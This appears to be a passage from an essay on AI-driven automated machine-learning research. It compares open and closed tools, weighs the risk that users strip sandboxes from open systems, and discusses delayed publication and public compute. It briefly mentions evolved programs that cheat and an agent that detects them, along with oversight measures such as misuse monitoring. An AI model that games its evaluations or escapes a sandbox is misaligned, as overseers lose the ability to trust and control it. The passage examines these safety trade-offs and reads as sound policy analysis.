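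Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the score to 0.977 (lower is better) by editing the training code. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model small enough to share the chip with the training run, reached 0.981, about two-thirds of Opus's improvement. TPE, a statistical method that uses no language model, did as well as Opus. A tiny open-weight model achieved nothing by editing code alone, but it matched Opus when combined with another statistical method.

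The scores varied between runs, so small differences mean little. But researchers without the strongest models are probably at only a small disadvantage when tuning a list of known settings. They are at a larger disadvantage when rewriting code, and frontier developers need to do both.

Hoppe and colleagues, the German team, worry about a wider divide. Stronger models often cost more to run or are available only from companies abroad, which raises questions about export controls, data security and whether a country can do its own research. They cite a similar concern in mathematics about a "digital divide" between people with and without AI. The best model in their first comparison was one of the cheapest to run, so the divide doesn't affect every project, but they tried each model only once in that comparison.

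### The case for openness

Openness lets people check claims without a company's permission. Because Karpathy had published autoresearch, Ferreira and colleagues could compare it with older methods, and they found that the older methods do as well. Nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on the search that sped up Gemini's training. METR (2026) makes a similar point about the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's records show how fast people were improving the result before agents joined, so METR can compare progress before and after.

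Improvements can also pass from one project to another. Training a model of GPT-2's ability cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy can now do it for about $73. He says many of the latest improvements came from modded-nanogpt, another public project. A student can start with all of them instead of rediscovering them.

Openness also prevents any single company from shutting everyone else out. Researchers who rent AlphaEvolve or need an invitation from Anthropic may worry about losing access if they publish a result the company dislikes, but those who use only open code and open-weight models don't have to.

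### Running the loop without safeguards

The main danger is that anyone who can download a system can remove its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues planned to release the Darwin Gödel Machine with a sandbox on by default and without components that grant elevated access to a computer. They discourage people from running it outside a sandbox but can't prevent it.

Published code can also become more capable without anyone improving it. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the test problems, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. A system that seems harmless when released may therefore be more dangerous a year later, when users can connect it to a better model.

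For now, a company whose closed model powers such a system can look for misuse and cut off the user, a safeguard that is lost with an open-weight model. Each additional group that can run such a system also adds to the chance of a serious accident, which is one argument for having few developers. But a system that tunes a GPT-2-sized model on one chip poses much less risk than one that could train a frontier model, so a lack of compute still limits the danger.

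### Does secrecy slow the race or protect a lead?

Anthropic says it redacted METR's report because the details would help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible but also commercially convenient. We can't observe Anthropic's motive, but we can compare its actions with those of a company worried mainly about the speed of AI development. Such a company would show the evidence to people who don't build AI, and Anthropic did show much of it to METR. Such a company would also slow its own work, because hiding a faster method while using it at full speed restrains only competitors. Anthropic took modest steps to slow down by waiting 14 days and delaying its next model.

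Such a company would also publish facts that give rivals nothing to copy, such as how often its agents fail or its reviewers miss a mistake. Anthropic does less well here. Ramez Naam complains that it releases less detail than OpenAI. Anthropic's argument justifies withholding a method, but it is a poor reason to withhold figures that only show how well the oversight works.

### Partial openness

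One compromise is to publish a method after a delay. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival when it finds a method that doubles its pace, and the rival can't use the method until the leader publishes it.

| When the leader publishes | Lead after two years, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival would need to catch up if the leader then stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 6 | 3 months |
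| After 6 months | 12 | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 18 | 9 months |
| Never | 30 | 30 months |

Publishing sooner keeps the lead small, which reduces concentration. But it also speeds up the rival and leaves the leader less time to stop and fix a safety problem. Publishing after six or 12 months still limits the lead, but doesn't give the method away immediately. The rival might also discover the method independently, so the lead in the last row is probably too large.

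The right publication delay also depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. If a new generation of models takes a month instead of a year, a method published after six months is six generations old. Such a delay helps prevent a faster race, but the publication then does little to help rivals or anyone checking the current model.

Sharing a method confidentially with evaluators or a government lets them check it earlier without giving it to competitors, so it helps oversight without speeding up AI development much. It does not reduce concentration, and could increase it if the government uses the method to build its own AI. Sharing with several independent evaluators instead would avoid that problem, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

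A public computing programme would give academic researchers chips and models they can't afford. Hoppe and colleagues already had something like this on a small scale. They used language models hosted by German research institutions and a computer partly funded by the German government. They limited the number of experiments to avoid taking more than their share of the hosted models.

With $1 billion for such a programme, a government could buy almost 14 million training runs of GPT-2's size at Karpathy's price, which is plenty for studying how algorithms behave in small models. But $1 billion is only about 0.14% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026. The programme would help outsiders test companies' claims long before it let them compete at the frontier.

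Public compute could also speed up the companies it was meant to counterbalance. If academics publish a better training algorithm, the companies with the most chips can use it on the largest scale. The programme could reduce this risk by reserving some of its compute for repeating companies' experiments and testing their models, rather than for finding faster training methods.

The most cautious proposal is to share only findings that matter for safety. This would help companies avoid each other's mistakes without handing over their best training methods, but it would leave power with the same few companies. Sharing safety findings can also speed up the search for better algorithms. For example, Vesper's second AI agent, which looks for programs that cheat, makes the search safer and keeps it from wasting its budget on false leads. Ishibashi and colleagues published the idea, so any company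 can now use it to make its own search more trustworthy and probably more productive.
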